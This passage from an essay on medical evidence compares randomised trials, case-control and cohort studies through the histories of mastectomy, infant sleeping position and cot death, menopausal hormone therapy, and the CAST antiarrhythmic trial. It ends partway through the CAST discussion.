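In Milan, Umberto Veronesi and his colleagues randomly assigned 701 women with tumours no larger than 2 centimetres to Halsted's radical mastectomy or to removal of a quarter of the breast followed by radiotherapy. Both groups had their armpit lymph nodes removed. After about 20 years, the cancer had come back in the treated breast in 30 of the women who had kept it, compared with 8 local recurrences after radical mastectomy. About 42 per cent of the women who had kept the breast had died, as had about 41 per cent of those who had radical mastectomy.

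An earlier trial at Guy's Hospital in London gives reason not to assume that less surgery is always as good. GPnotebook's *Atkins et al. (1972)* describes how the trial compared radical mastectomy with wide removal of the tumour, with radiotherapy in both groups. Women with stage II disease, the more advanced of the two stages in the trial, survived less well after the smaller operation. The radiotherapy dose was too low, which probably explains the result, but the result suggests that uncontrolled cancer in the breast or armpit can cause deaths.

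More recent observational evidence favours the smaller operation. Among 48,986 Swedish women who had surgery between 2008 and 2017, those who kept the breast and had radiotherapy lived longer than those who had a mastectomy, even after adjustment for tumour characteristics, other illnesses and income. *The Role of Adjuvant Radiotherapy in the Treatment of Breast Cancer* suggests that the smaller operation may improve survival but does not rule out selection bias. Surgeons had badly misjudged radical mastectomy because of such bias, so the randomised trials are a safer guide.

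### Was Halsted wrong to operate?

Halsted operated at a time when breast cancer was usually much more advanced at diagnosis than it is today. In the 1880 Philadelphia series, 70 per cent of the 616 women had cancer growing into the skin by the time they saw a doctor, and in a quarter it had broken through as an open sore. Halsted had no effective drugs, and the radiotherapy that later made smaller operations safer did not yet exist.

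Controlling the cancer locally was therefore valuable even if it didn't prolong life. Mynter described a woman of 53 whose cancer had come back in her armpit six times after earlier operations. Her arm had swollen to three times the size of the other and she needed constant morphine. He amputated the arm at the shoulder to reach the tumour. A woman had good reason to want a radical mastectomy if it could spare her this. No trial compared the operations in patients like Halsted's, so B-04 cannot show that a smaller operation would have served them as well in 1894.

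Fisher's model is also incomplete. Retsky and colleagues note that radiotherapy reduced deaths from breast cancer by about 3 per cent in the pooled trials, but that damage to the heart cancelled out the gain. In two later trials that limited the dose to the heart, radiotherapy after mastectomy improved ten-year survival by 9 and 10 percentage points in women at high risk. Some cancers evidently do spread from what local treatment leaves behind. (Retsky and colleagues also suspect that surgery itself can wake dormant tumours elsewhere in the body. B-04 could not test this, since everyone in it had surgery.)

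This defence of Halsted is much weaker for the surgeons who still performed his operation in the 1960s. They saw smaller tumours and had radiotherapy, and a randomised trial had already found no advantage for an even larger operation. Women who had radical mastectomies lost chest muscles and often the full use of an arm, with no demonstrated gain in survival over less extensive surgery. However, the trials do not show that the operation raised mortality.

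## Case-control studies: putting infants to sleep face down

In the 1955 edition of his childcare manual, the American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended that babies sleep on their backs, but in the 1956 edition he recommended that they sleep on their fronts. Other doctors also recommended front sleeping for decades, until researchers overturned the advice by studying sudden infant deaths, without a randomised trial. A sudden infant death, or cot death, is the death of a baby under one year old, usually during sleep, for which an investigation finds no cause.

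### Why doctors recommended the front

In the 1958 edition, Spock reasoned that a baby lying on his back is "more likely to choke on the vomitus" if he vomits, and tends to turn his head to the same side, which may flatten it. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 83 books and pamphlets on infant care available in Britain. Before 1954, only one recommended putting infants to sleep on their front. From then until 1988 many did, and some added that the position reduced wind or made breathing easier.

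The fear of choking may have come partly from military medicine. In the Second World War and the Korean War, medics laid unconscious soldiers half on their fronts so that they would not inhale vomit. Högberg and Bergström describe this as one likely reason American doctors began to favour a similar position for babies (*Läkarråd ökade risken för plötslig spädbarnsdöd*, "Doctors' advice increased the risk of sudden infant death", 1997). But a healthy baby, unlike an unconscious soldier, can cough and swallow.

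In the 1960s, physiologists studying mainly premature babies also reported that those lying on their fronts regurgitated less and had less colic. Speakers presented the benefits of front sleeping at a paediatric congress in Vienna in 1971. According to Robinson's *The Politics of Cot Death* (2003), they convinced the Dutch paediatricians in the audience, the press repeated the advice, and by 1986 the Dutch cot death rate had tripled.

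Bhat, Leipala and colleagues (2002) noted in *Effect of posture on oxygenation and respiratory function in prematurely born infants* that premature babies get more oxygen when lying on their fronts. A more recent study of 48 very small premature babies, *Prone Positioning Was Associated With Less Hypoxemic Events*, found that episodes of low oxygen or slow heartbeat were almost halved in that position, although pauses in breathing became more frequent.

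### From the hospital to the home

Oxygen readings in hospital were a surrogate marker, and a poor one for healthy babies at home. Staff in a neonatal unit watch babies constantly and can step in when breathing falters, whereas a baby at home sleeps for hours unwatched. Sudden infant deaths are also most common between two and four months of age, when most premature babies have already left hospital.

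Högberg and Bergström blame the habit of turning routines for patients into advice for everyone. In Sweden the advice seems to have spread by word of mouth. They found no article on the benefits of sleeping face down in the country's main medical journal between 1964 and 1978, and no official circular, so there was no formal proposal for anyone to challenge. Robinson also cites an American study in which poor black mothers put their babies face down because hospital staff had done so.

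Doctors had measured the benefit of sleeping face down in premature babies. *Sleeping position amongst preterm infants after discharge* (2003) concludes that, whatever the benefits in hospital, sleeping face down after going home is much more dangerous for these babies than for babies born at term.

Some older people objected to the new advice. In 1965 Bergström left his first son asleep on his stomach in a pram outside a shop in Umeå, and an elderly woman rushed in to warn the parents.

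Doctors had also received a warning in 1944, when Harold Abramson, a New York pathologist, reported that about two-thirds of babies thought to have suffocated were lying face down, although babies did not usually sleep that way. New York State briefly campaigned against the position. A year later the paediatrician Paul Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under a rubber sheet. The babies also moved when something obstructed their breathing. Woolley rejected Abramson's explanation, partly because it made parents feel guilty. His experiment was evidence against suffocation by blankets, but it could not show that sleeping face down was safe.

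### Starting with the deaths

Britain had roughly 2 sudden infant deaths per 1,000 births in the late 1980s. At that rate, a doctor with 100 new babies a year would see one such death every five years. A case-control study gets around this rarity by starting with babies who died (the cases) and comparing how they slept with how similar living babies (the controls) slept.

The best-known example comes from Avon, in south-west England. Fleming, Gilbert and colleagues (1990), in *Interaction between bedding and sleeping position in the sudden infant death syndrome*, compared each baby who died with two living babies of the same age, and interviewed the controls' parents within 72 hours of the death. These counts are worked back from percentages in Gilbert's review:

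| | Babies who died | Living controls |
|---|---|---|
| Slept on the front | 62 | 76 |
| Slept in another position | 5 | 55 |
| Odds of sleeping on the front | 62 ÷ 5 = 12.4 | 76 ÷ 55 = 1.38 |

The odds ratio is 12.4 ÷ 1.38, or about 9. Because the researchers chose how many controls to include, we can't calculate a baby's risk of dying from the table. But when an outcome is this rare, the odds ratio is very close to the relative risk. So if the comparison was fair, babies who slept on their fronts were about nine times as likely to die as other babies.

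The case-control comparison may have been biased, because bereaved parents may remember differently from other parents, and confounding is possible too. Tasmanian researchers avoided the memory problem in *Prospective cohort study of prone sleeping position and sudden infant death syndrome* (1991) by recording how high-risk babies slept before any of them died. But only 23 of the 3,110 babies died, and sleeping position was known for only 15 of those. According to the figures in Gilbert's review, 60 per cent of the 15 had slept on their fronts, compared with 33 per cent of the others, an odds ratio of about 3.

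### What the evidence showed by 1970

Ruth Gilbert, who had worked on the Avon study, later asked when doctors could first have known. She and her colleagues found 40 studies and pooled them in order of publication. By 1970 there were two, from London and Northern Ireland. Together they gave an odds ratio of 2.93 for the front compared with the back, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 7.47. (The percentages in the review's own table imply an odds ratio above 5 in each study, so the table and the pooled figure cannot both be right. They point the same way.)

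This evidence was limited. In the London study, coroners recorded how the dead babies were found, whereas health visitors recorded how the controls usually slept. Babies can roll over, so the position a baby was found in may not have matched its usual one. When Gilbert and colleagues compared sleeping on the front with all other positions combined, the result did not become statistically significant until 1986. But nobody had shown that sleeping on the front saved healthy babies' lives, so even weak evidence of harm was a good reason to stop recommending it.

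The two studies should at least have prompted further research. No study of sleeping position that met the review's criteria appeared between 1970 and 1986, although several teams were collecting data. The Northern Irish investigator doubted his own result. An American team reported that 85 per cent of its cases were found face down and said this was normal in the community, but gave no control data. The last book in Gilbert's collection to recommend putting infants to sleep on their front dates from 1988. After opinion changed, the first book to advise against it appeared in 1992, and the books did not consistently recommend sleeping on the back until 1995.

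Confounding also hid some of the harm. While doctors recommended front sleeping, the families most likely to follow their advice were those whose babies were already at low risk. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. It fits their finding that the pooled odds ratio was 2.95 in studies done before the advice changed and 6.91 afterwards, when the same kind of family had switched to the back. Front sleeping may also have become more dangerous after the change, because babies who are not used to it are at especially high risk when placed that way.

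Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the advice caused 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991. They assumed that without it, the rate of sudden deaths after the first month of life would have stayed at 0.6 per 1,000 births, as it was in the year after the national campaign. This attributes every death above that rate to the advice and supposes that parents in 1974 would have responded to such a campaign as parents did in 1991. They call the estimate crude, and their figure of at least 50,000 deaths in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia is rougher still. It seems safe to conclude that thousands of deaths in Britain were avoidable, but the exact number is uncertain.

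### Turning babies over

The first reversal followed a much-publicised lecture in the Netherlands in October 1987. *Sleeping position for infants and cot death in The Netherlands 1985-91* (de Jonge, Burgmeijer and colleagues, 1993) describes the lecture. Other countries followed at different times. The table combines that paper's figures with those from Högberg and Bergström, Gilbert and colleagues, the Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026), and *Characteristics of Sudden Unexpected Infant Deaths* from the CDC, the American public health agency.

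| Place | Change in advice | Healthy babies sleeping on the front | Sudden infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lecture, October 1987 | About half, then 19% a year later | 1.04 (1986) to 0.44 (1991) |
| Hordaland, Norway | Campaign, January 1990 | 64% to 8% | Halved |
| New Zealand | Campaign, 1991 | 43% (1987–88) to 3% (1991–93) | Halved within a few years |
| United Kingdom | Avon study, July 1990; campaign, November 1991 | 58% in Avon (1987–89); 3% in three English regions (1993–95) | 2 (1989) to 0.5 (decade after the campaign) |
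| United States | Paediatricians' advice, 1992; campaign, 1994 | 72% in six areas (1978–79); 35% in Chicago (1993–96) | 1.55 (1990) to 0.94 (1999), all sudden unexpected deaths |

In the United States, the combined rate of sudden infant death syndrome, accidental suffocation in bed and deaths of unknown cause fell by 39 per cent in the 1990s. Doctors relabelling deaths from one of these categories to another cannot explain that fall. In the Netherlands, de Jonge and colleagues thought the true fall was larger than the registered one.

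Relabelling matters more after 1999. The American rate of accidental suffocation in bed rose from 3.44 per 100,000 births in 1990 to 25.5 in 2019, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, while the combined rate in 2020 was almost the same as in 1999. Any fall after 1999 in deaths labelled as sudden infant death syndrome is therefore probably mostly due to relabelling.

Smoking during pregnancy is a major cause of sudden infant deaths, but Högberg and Bergström report that mothers' smoking did not change while the deaths fell. Better medical care is also an unlikely explanation for the fall. Infant deaths from other causes had declined through the 1970s and 1980s without a matching fall in sudden deaths. To explain the later fall, better care would have had to halve sudden deaths within a few years, at a different time in each country, just as parents there stopped putting their babies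 to sleep face down.

The *Clinical Evidence Handbook* notes that in some countries deaths began to fall before the national campaign. This is to be expected in Britain, where parents had already heard the news. *Can the fall in Avon's sudden infant death rate be explained* (Wigfield, Fleming and colleagues, 1992) examined deaths in Avon from February 1990, after local publicity. By then only 28 per cent of the matched controls slept on their fronts, about half the earlier figure.

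### Deaths today

Progress has stalled in the United States. The combined rate rose from 92.9 per 100,000 births in 2020 to 100.9 in 2022, then fell back to 93.6 in 2024, according to CDC's *Trends in SUID Rates by Cause of Death, 1990—2024*. The 2024 rate amounted to about 3,400 deaths, according to Hetter's *Changing the way you put your baby to bed* (2026). Infant mortality from all causes nevertheless reached a record low in 2025, according to ABC News' *US infant mortality rate fell to an all-time low* (2026). In England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics counted 164 unexplained infant deaths in 2023, or 0.28 per 1,000 births.

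About a fifth of American mothers still put their infants to sleep in positions other than on the back during the first six months, according to *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024).

### How the position might kill

Researchers still do not know exactly why sleeping on the front is dangerous. The best-supported explanation is poor arousal. A baby short of oxygen normally wakes and moves, and experiments show that babies on their fronts are harder to wake. A chapter in Duncan and Byard's *SIDS Sudden Infant and Early Childhood Death* (2018) describes wide agreement that the deaths involve a failure to wake and immature control of the heart and breathing.

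Poor arousal would also explain why the advice was popular. Babies slept longer and cried less on their fronts, which parents and doctors took as a benefit. Högberg and Bergström quote a Tanzanian epidemiologist who said that people there had always avoided laying babies on their stomachs because they "slept so deeply" in that position.

A second theory is that a baby lying face down breathes in air it has just breathed out, so carbon dioxide builds up around the face. This would help explain why soft bedding raises the risk about 21-fold for babies on their fronts, compared with fivefold overall. But no measurements from babies who died confirm the theory.

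The evidence for overheating is also indirect. Experiments link sleeping face down to overheating, and in one study bedding covered the heads of 24.6 per cent of babies who died and 3.2 per cent of controls. But covered heads could equally have led to death by suffocation or by rebreathing exhaled air. These processes may well act together, and *Death from Failed Protection* concludes that it remains unclear how avoiding the position protects babies.

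Spock's prediction that babies on their backs would be more likely to choke on vomit failed. Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence that these babies inhale vomit more often. The Lullaby Trust, a British charity, cites a study of 111 newborns in which those on their backs still brought up milk but had no serious breathing trouble. A study that small could miss a rare accident, but if choking had been a common danger, turning millions of babies onto their backs should have made it obvious. Spock was right about flattened heads, which became about twice as common with back sleeping but are usually harmless.

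### Why nobody ran a trial

A trial would have been feasible when the advice was new. If 1 in 1,000 babies died sleeping on their backs and 3 in 1,000 died sleeping face down, a trial of about 16,000 babies would have had a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The Ghanaian vitamin A trial enrolled more than that. But doctors thought sleeping face down was safe and saw no need for a trial. Once they suspected it was unsafe, they could not ethically assign babies to sleep that way. *Sleep position and sleep apnea in newborns* gives the same reason for relying on observational data today.

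Observational studies were enough to show that putting infants to sleep on their fronts raised mortality, because the effect was large and the most likely confounding had made it look smaller. The hospital records on bloodletting had neither advantage. Deaths also fell in one country after another soon after parents changed how they put infants to sleep, which is much stronger evidence than a single comparison between families.

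## Cohort studies against randomised trials: hormone therapy after menopause

Although observational studies corrected doctors' advice on infant sleep, they were misleading about hormones after menopause. Most of the misleading ones were cohort studies, which follow people over time and compare those who take a treatment with those who do not. By the 1990s these studies suggested that oestrogen prevented a third or more of heart attacks, and many doctors prescribed it for that purpose. Randomised trials then found no such protection, and in one trial the women on hormones had more heart attacks.

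### From hot flushes to heart disease

Doctors first gave oestrogen for hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause. According to Dopico's *The HRT Boomerang* (2026), manufacturers widened the market by funding a best-seller in 1966. Its author, the gynaecologist Robert Wilson, called menopause a "deficiency disease" that oestrogen could reverse. American sales rose from $17 million in 1962 to $69 million in 1973. Researchers then linked oestrogen to cancer of the womb lining, so doctors began adding a progestin, a second hormone that protects the lining. Women who had had a hysterectomy could still take oestrogen alone.

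There was good reason to think that oestrogen protects the heart. Heart disease is uncommon in women before menopause and much more common afterwards, when the ovaries make little oestrogen. Oestrogen tablets also lower LDL cholesterol, which builds up in artery walls, and raise HDL cholesterol, which doctors then regarded as protective. On this reasoning, replacing the hormone should have restored the protection. However, the Coronary Drug Project had already given oestrogen to men after heart attacks and stopped the higher dose because those men had more non-fatal heart attacks and blood clots.

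The best-known support came from the Nurses' Health Study, in which Harvard researchers have sent questionnaires to about 120,000 American nurses every two years since 1976. In 1991 they reported that major coronary disease was just over half as likely in nurses taking oestrogen as in those who had never taken it (relative risk 0.56, confidence interval 0.40 to 0.80). In 1997 they reported that current hormone users were 37 per cent less likely to die of any cause.

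Other cohort studies found similar results. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that pooled the observational studies and estimated the relative risk of coronary heart disease at 0.70 (0.65 to 0.75) with oestrogen alone and 0.66 (0.53 to 0.84) with combined therapy. The first interval is very narrow, but the estimate could still be wrong, because pooling does not remove any bias the studies share.

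In 1992 the American College of Physicians advised that hormone therapy was likely to benefit women who had heart disease or a high risk of it. American prescriptions for hormone therapy had risen from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, making it the country's most commonly prescribed treatment.

### Better cholesterol, as many heart attacks

The first large trial was the Heart and Estrogen/Progestin Replacement Study (HERS), published in 1998. It randomly assigned 2,763 women who already had coronary disease, with an average age of 67, to combined therapy or placebo and followed them for about four years.

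As the theory predicted, LDL cholesterol was 11 per cent lower and HDL cholesterol 10 per cent higher in the hormone group than in the placebo group. But 172 women on hormones had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, against 176 on placebo. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* gives the hazard ratio as 0.99 (0.80 to 1.22). Blood clots in the veins were almost three times as common with hormones. There were 131 deaths in the hormone group and 123 in the placebo group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

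The hazard ratio for heart attack fell from 1.52 in the first year to 0.67 in the fourth and fifth, so some doctors hoped that a longer trial would show a benefit. However, if hormones cause heart attacks early on, the most vulnerable women leave the treated group first, and the remaining women look healthier than those on placebo even if the drug does nothing for them. The investigators extended the follow-up to 6.8 years and still found no overall benefit.

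### The Women's Health Initiative

HERS could not show whether hormones protect healthy women, and the Women's Health Initiative (WHI) was designed to find out. Between 1993 and 1998 it enrolled more than 27,000 women aged 50 to 79 (average 63). According to *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials*, the investigators assigned 16,608 women with a uterus to combined therapy or placebo, and 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy to oestrogen alone or placebo.

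Both trials ended early. The combined trial stopped in 2002, when its safety monitors saw too many breast cancers. The National Institutes of Health stopped the other in 2004 because oestrogen was causing strokes and not protecting the heart. The results below come from the trials' first reports, with absolute differences per 10,000 women per year.

| | Combined therapy: hazard ratio | Difference in cases | Oestrogen alone: hazard ratio | Difference in cases |
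|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or coronary death | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63) | 7 more | 0.91 (0.75 to 1.12) | 5 fewer |
| Stroke | 1.41 (1.07 to 1.85) | 8 more | 1.39 (1.10 to 1.77) | 12 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 (1.00 to 1.59) | 8 more | 0.77 (0.59 to 1.01) | 7 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 (0.45 to 0.98) | 5 fewer | 0.61 (0.41 to 0.91) | 6 fewer |
| Death from any cause | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.18) | 1 fewer | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) | 3 more |

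The added risk to any one woman was small. Over five years, combined therapy caused about one more heart attack or coronary death for every 290 women. A woman with severe hot flushes might reasonably accept that. But a healthy woman who took the tablets only to protect her heart was raising the risk her doctor had promised they would lower. If a million such women took them, each year there would be about 700 more coronary events, 800 more strokes and 800 more breast cancers, but 500 fewer broken hips.

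The trials probably understate both the benefits and the harms of the tablets for women who take them consistently. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports that women in the oestrogen-alone trial took more than 80 per cent of their tablets for a median of only 3.5 years.

Neither trial showed a rise in total mortality. *Comparing Cancer Risks and Mortality between Phytopharmaceuticals and Estrogen-Progestogen Medications* quotes the hazard ratios for death over 18 years that the investigators reported in 2017: 1.02 (0.96 to 1.08) for combined therapy, 0.94 (0.88 to 1.01) for oestrogen alone and 0.99 (0.94 to 1.03) for the two trials pooled. These intervals are narrow, but the women were no longer taking the trial tablets for most of the 18 years, which would dilute any effect. The figures for combined therapy during treatment are compatible with anything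 from an 18 per cent fall in the death rate to an 18 per cent rise, but not with the 37 per cent fall that the Nurses' Health Study had suggested.

### Why the cohorts were wrong

The disagreement was not confined to one cohort and one trial. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* compared 26 randomised trials with 47 observational studies:

| | Randomised trials | Observational studies |
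|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| Blood clots in the veins | 1.70 | 1.32 |
| Death from any cause | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Most people first attributed the discrepancy to healthy-user bias. Women who ask for a preventive treatment and keep taking it tend to be richer, slimmer and more active than other women, and would have fewer heart attacks even without it. The homicide finding that Howick mentions is a sign of such differences. The bias would also explain why the observational estimates in the table are lower than the trial estimates even for blood clots, which hormones clearly cause.

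The cohorts also missed early heart attacks. *Point*, an article on how to study drugs people already take, explains that the cohorts began with current users, most of whom had passed through the dangerous first years of treatment. A woman who had a fatal heart attack a few months after starting treatment never entered the study as a user.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 women who start hormones have 60 heart attacks in the first year and 35 in each of the next four, while 10,000 similar women who don't start have 40 every year. After five years both groups have had 200 heart attacks, and a trial would correctly find no difference. A cohort study that begins in the second year would count 140 against 160, and hormones would wrongly appear to prevent one heart attack in eight.

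The third explanation is age. Most women in the cohorts had started hormones around menopause, but about two-thirds of the WHI participants were over 60. Oestrogen might slow the early growth of fatty deposits in healthy arteries but trigger clots in arteries that are already diseased. Both sets of results would then be right, because the studies followed different women. This theory is plausible, but it needs its own evidence, because the theory that led doctors to prescribe hormones for the heart was also plausible.

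### Analysing the nurses as if they were in a trial

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) tested some of these explanations in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* by dividing the Nurses' Health Study into a sequence of imaginary trials. For each trial, they took the women who would have been eligible for the WHI at that point and compared those who had just started combined therapy with those who had not. Like the WHI investigators, they kept each woman in her original group even if she later stopped or started treatment. They also made a second estimate that adjusted for these changes.

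| Hazard ratio for coronary heart disease | By original group | Adjusted for adherence |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) | 1.61 (0.97 to 2.66) |
| Entire follow-up | 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) | 0.98 (0.66 to 1.49) |
| Started within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) | 0.54 (0.19 to 1.51) |
| Started later | 1.12 (0.84 to 1.48) | 1.20 (0.78 to 1.84) |

The large protective effect disappeared, although the data came from the same nurses. Heart attacks seemed to rise in the first two years, as they had in HERS. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and in length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining gap between the nurses' results and the trial's.

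If healthy habits had been the main reason for the original result, they should have distorted the new analysis too, so the way researchers had counted users was probably a bigger problem than many critics assumed. However, comparing women from the moment they start treatment does remove some healthy-user bias, because women who stay on a tablet for years are an unusual group. The reanalysis also calls for caution because every interval in the table includes 1, so the results are consistent with both the WHI and a modest benefit, and because Hernán and colleagues already knew the trial's result when they designed their analysis.

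*Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) turned the approach into a general method. Researchers describe the randomised trial they would like to run, then imitate it as closely as they can with existing records. The RCT-DUPLICATE project tested this by emulating 32 drug trials with American insurance data. The results agreed closely with the trials for the half that the researchers could imitate well, and much less closely for the rest. This is encouraging, but researchers who have no trial to compare with may not know whether their own imitation is close enough to trust.

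### The argument today

American doctors are now prescribing hormones again, mainly for symptoms. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put a boxed warning, its most serious kind, on every oestrogen product for menopause. On 10 November 2025 the government announced that it would remove most of these warnings. The consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills reports that the FDA relied on newer analyses in which the risk to the heart varied with a woman's age and the timing of treatment.

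The FDA changed the labels of six hormone therapy products in February 2026 and three more in October, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). The changes removed statements about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warnings, but the warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere in the prescribing information.

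Supporters of the change have a strong case that a single warning was too broad for younger women with symptoms. ABC News' *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (2026) reports that JoAnn Manson, a Harvard professor who helped lead the WHI, said the old warning had discouraged patients and doctors. Mass General Brigham's *Hormone Therapy Found Safe for the Hearts of Women Below Age 60* reports that a later analysis of the WHI's data found no increase in heart risk among women aged 50 to 59 with bothersome symptoms, but a high risk for those starting after 70.

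In October 2026 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists updated its menopause treatment guidelines for the first time since 2014 and recommended hormones as a first choice for hot flushes and night sweats. The advice applies mainly to women with symptoms who are under 60 or within ten years of their last period (Goodlede, *ACOG updates menopause treatment guidelines for the first time since 2014*, 2026).

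Critics object to how the FDA made its decision. It convened no advisory committee, either in November 2025 or for the October label changes, and officials said in October that they could provide the supporting evidence later. Reshma Ramachandran, a health services researcher at Yale, warned that sweeping label changes could make harms less visible, particularly to women who have had hormone-sensitive cancers. Other doctors worry about how sellers promote the drugs. Manhardt (2026) reports in *Menopause hormone therapy is being sold as an anti-aging miracle* that experts consider the advertised protection against heart disease and dementia unproven. The FDA may well have reached a reasonable conclusion about the boxed warning, but it would have been better to publish the evidence first, especially since doctors had overestimated the treatment's benefits before.

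Supporters also cite a large study from Clalit, an Israeli health insurer, presented at the American Heart Association meeting in November 2026. Swain (2026), in *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk*, reports that hormones did not raise the risk of heart attack, stroke, blood clots or death in women aged 45 to 59. According to Хусаинов (2026), in *Гормональная терапия при менопаузе не повысила риск инфаркта за 12 лет* ("Hormone therapy at menopause did not raise heart attack risk over 12 years"), the researchers emulated a trial with the records of 52,330 women who had no history of heart disease, clots or cancer. Half had started hormones. The other half had recently seen a gynaecologist but took none, and resembled the first half in age, weight, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and income. Over an average of 12 years, 4.4 per cent of the hormone group and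 4.6 per cent of the others developed cardiovascular disease, while 1.3 per cent and 1.2 per cent respectively died before age 80.

The records did not cover diet, exercise or the severity of symptoms, the researchers counted only the first product each woman received, and they have published only an abstract. The blood clot results are another reason for doubt. Clots occurred in 0.33 per cent of women in each group, or about 86 women, and results were similar for tablets, patches and gels. The relative risk was therefore 1, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 1.35, whereas in randomised trials it was 1.70. Many women probably stopped treatment during those 12 years, which would hide some of the effect, but because the study did not detect this known harm, it is weak evidence that other harms are absent.

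A Swedish study did find harm in women of similar age. *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2024) used prescription records for 919,614 women aged 50 to 58 to emulate a new trial every month from 2007 to 2018. Tablets combining oestrogen and progestin were associated with more heart disease and blood clots, according to Scimex's *Specific hormone therapies linked to heart and clot risks for menopausal women*. Starting at this age therefore does not guarantee safety, and the type of preparation seems to matter.

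Claims that hormones protect the heart have also returned. HealthDay's *Hormone therapy for menopause might have heart health benefits* (2026) describes a new study in which users had a 22 per cent lower risk of heart disease, and women who started within ten years of menopause benefited most. The older observational studies had found almost the same reduction in heart attacks, 21 per cent, which the trials did not confirm. The new result may be right for younger women, but only a large trial that enrols them near menopause could establish it. Recent evidence on mortality fits the WHI. ReachMD's *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Long-Term Mortality in a Danish Cohort* (2026) reports that women who had used hormones did not die at a higher rate.

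The harm from hormone therapy depends on the patient or is disputed. Older women who took hormones to prevent heart disease got no protection and had more strokes, and those on combined therapy also had more heart attacks and breast cancers. No trial has shown that the treatment raises total mortality. For a woman near menopause with severe symptoms, the benefits may well outweigh the risks, depending on which preparation she takes.

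## Randomised trials of heart drugs: rhythm suppression and stronger contraction

A trial of two heart-rhythm drugs, encainide and flecainide, found a rise in total deaths, which none of the large hormone trials had found. Its investigators stopped giving the two drugs in April 1989, after patients on them had died about two and a half times as often as patients on placebo. Both drugs were widely used at the time. Every patient in the comparison had already responded to one of the trial's drugs as the theory predicted.

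### Extra beats as a predictor of death

A heartbeat normally starts in pacemaker cells near the top of the heart and spreads to the ventricles, the main pumping chambers. After a heart attack, some beats start too early, in the ventricles themselves. Many patients never notice these beats, but they can lead to ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver instead of pumping and the patient dies within minutes unless an electric shock restores the rhythm.

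Patients with extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I* cites a study in which short runs of extra beats more than a week after a heart attack were associated with twice the risk of sudden death. Badly damaged hearts produce more extra beats, so the beats might only have been a sign of damage. But several studies suggested that they predicted sudden death independently of the damage, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)*. Doctors inferred that the beats set off fibrillation and that suppressing them would save lives. This inference was reasonable, but researchers can adjust only for damage they can measure, and a drug that suppresses extra beats may also affect the heart in other ways.

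Doctors prescribed class I drugs, which block the sodium channels of heart cells, without evidence that the drugs reduced sudden deaths, according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*.

Judging drugs by whether they suppressed extra beats also led researchers away from a better treatment. John Hampton's team in Nottingham studied beta-blockers, which blunt the effect of adrenaline on the heart, before testing lorcainide. The team lost interest in beta-blockers because they had little or no effect on extra beats after a heart attack, as Hampton recalls in his James Lind Library essay. *Effects of prophylactic antiarrhythmic drug therapy in acute myocardial infarction* (1993) later pooled 138 trials with 98,000 patients. Beta-blockers cut the odds of death by 19 per cent (odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.75 to 0.87), while class I drugs raised them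 by 14 per cent (1.14, 1.01 to 1.28).

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began with a pilot study of 502 heart attack survivors, who took one of four drugs or a placebo for a year. The investigators counted a drug as effective if it removed at least 70 per cent of a patient's extra beats and 90 per cent of the runs of consecutive extra beats. Flecainide did so in 83 per cent of patients and placebo in 37 per cent, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010). The placebo figure shows how much the number of extra beats varied without an active drug. Patients on encainide and flecainide had fewer side effects than those on placebo. With about 100 patients in each group, the study was too small to show whether the drugs prevented deaths.

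The full trial, CAST, began in June 1987 at 27 centres and was meant to include 4,400 patients (Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*). Patients needed at least six extra beats an hour on a recording of 18 hours or more. Their ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle pumped out with each beat, could be no higher than 55 per cent within 90 days of their heart attack, or 40 per cent after that.

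Doctors then tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine in an open-label phase, in which they and their patients knew the drug was active. A patient went on to the main trial only if a drug removed at least 80 per cent of the extra beats and 90 per cent of the runs, according to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to continue on an active drug or switch to placebo, without the patients or their doctors knowing which.

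This design favoured the theory because it excluded patients whose extra beats the drugs could not suppress and those who could not tolerate the drugs. It may also have hidden some of the harm, because the comparison left out any patients whom a drug killed in the open-label phase.

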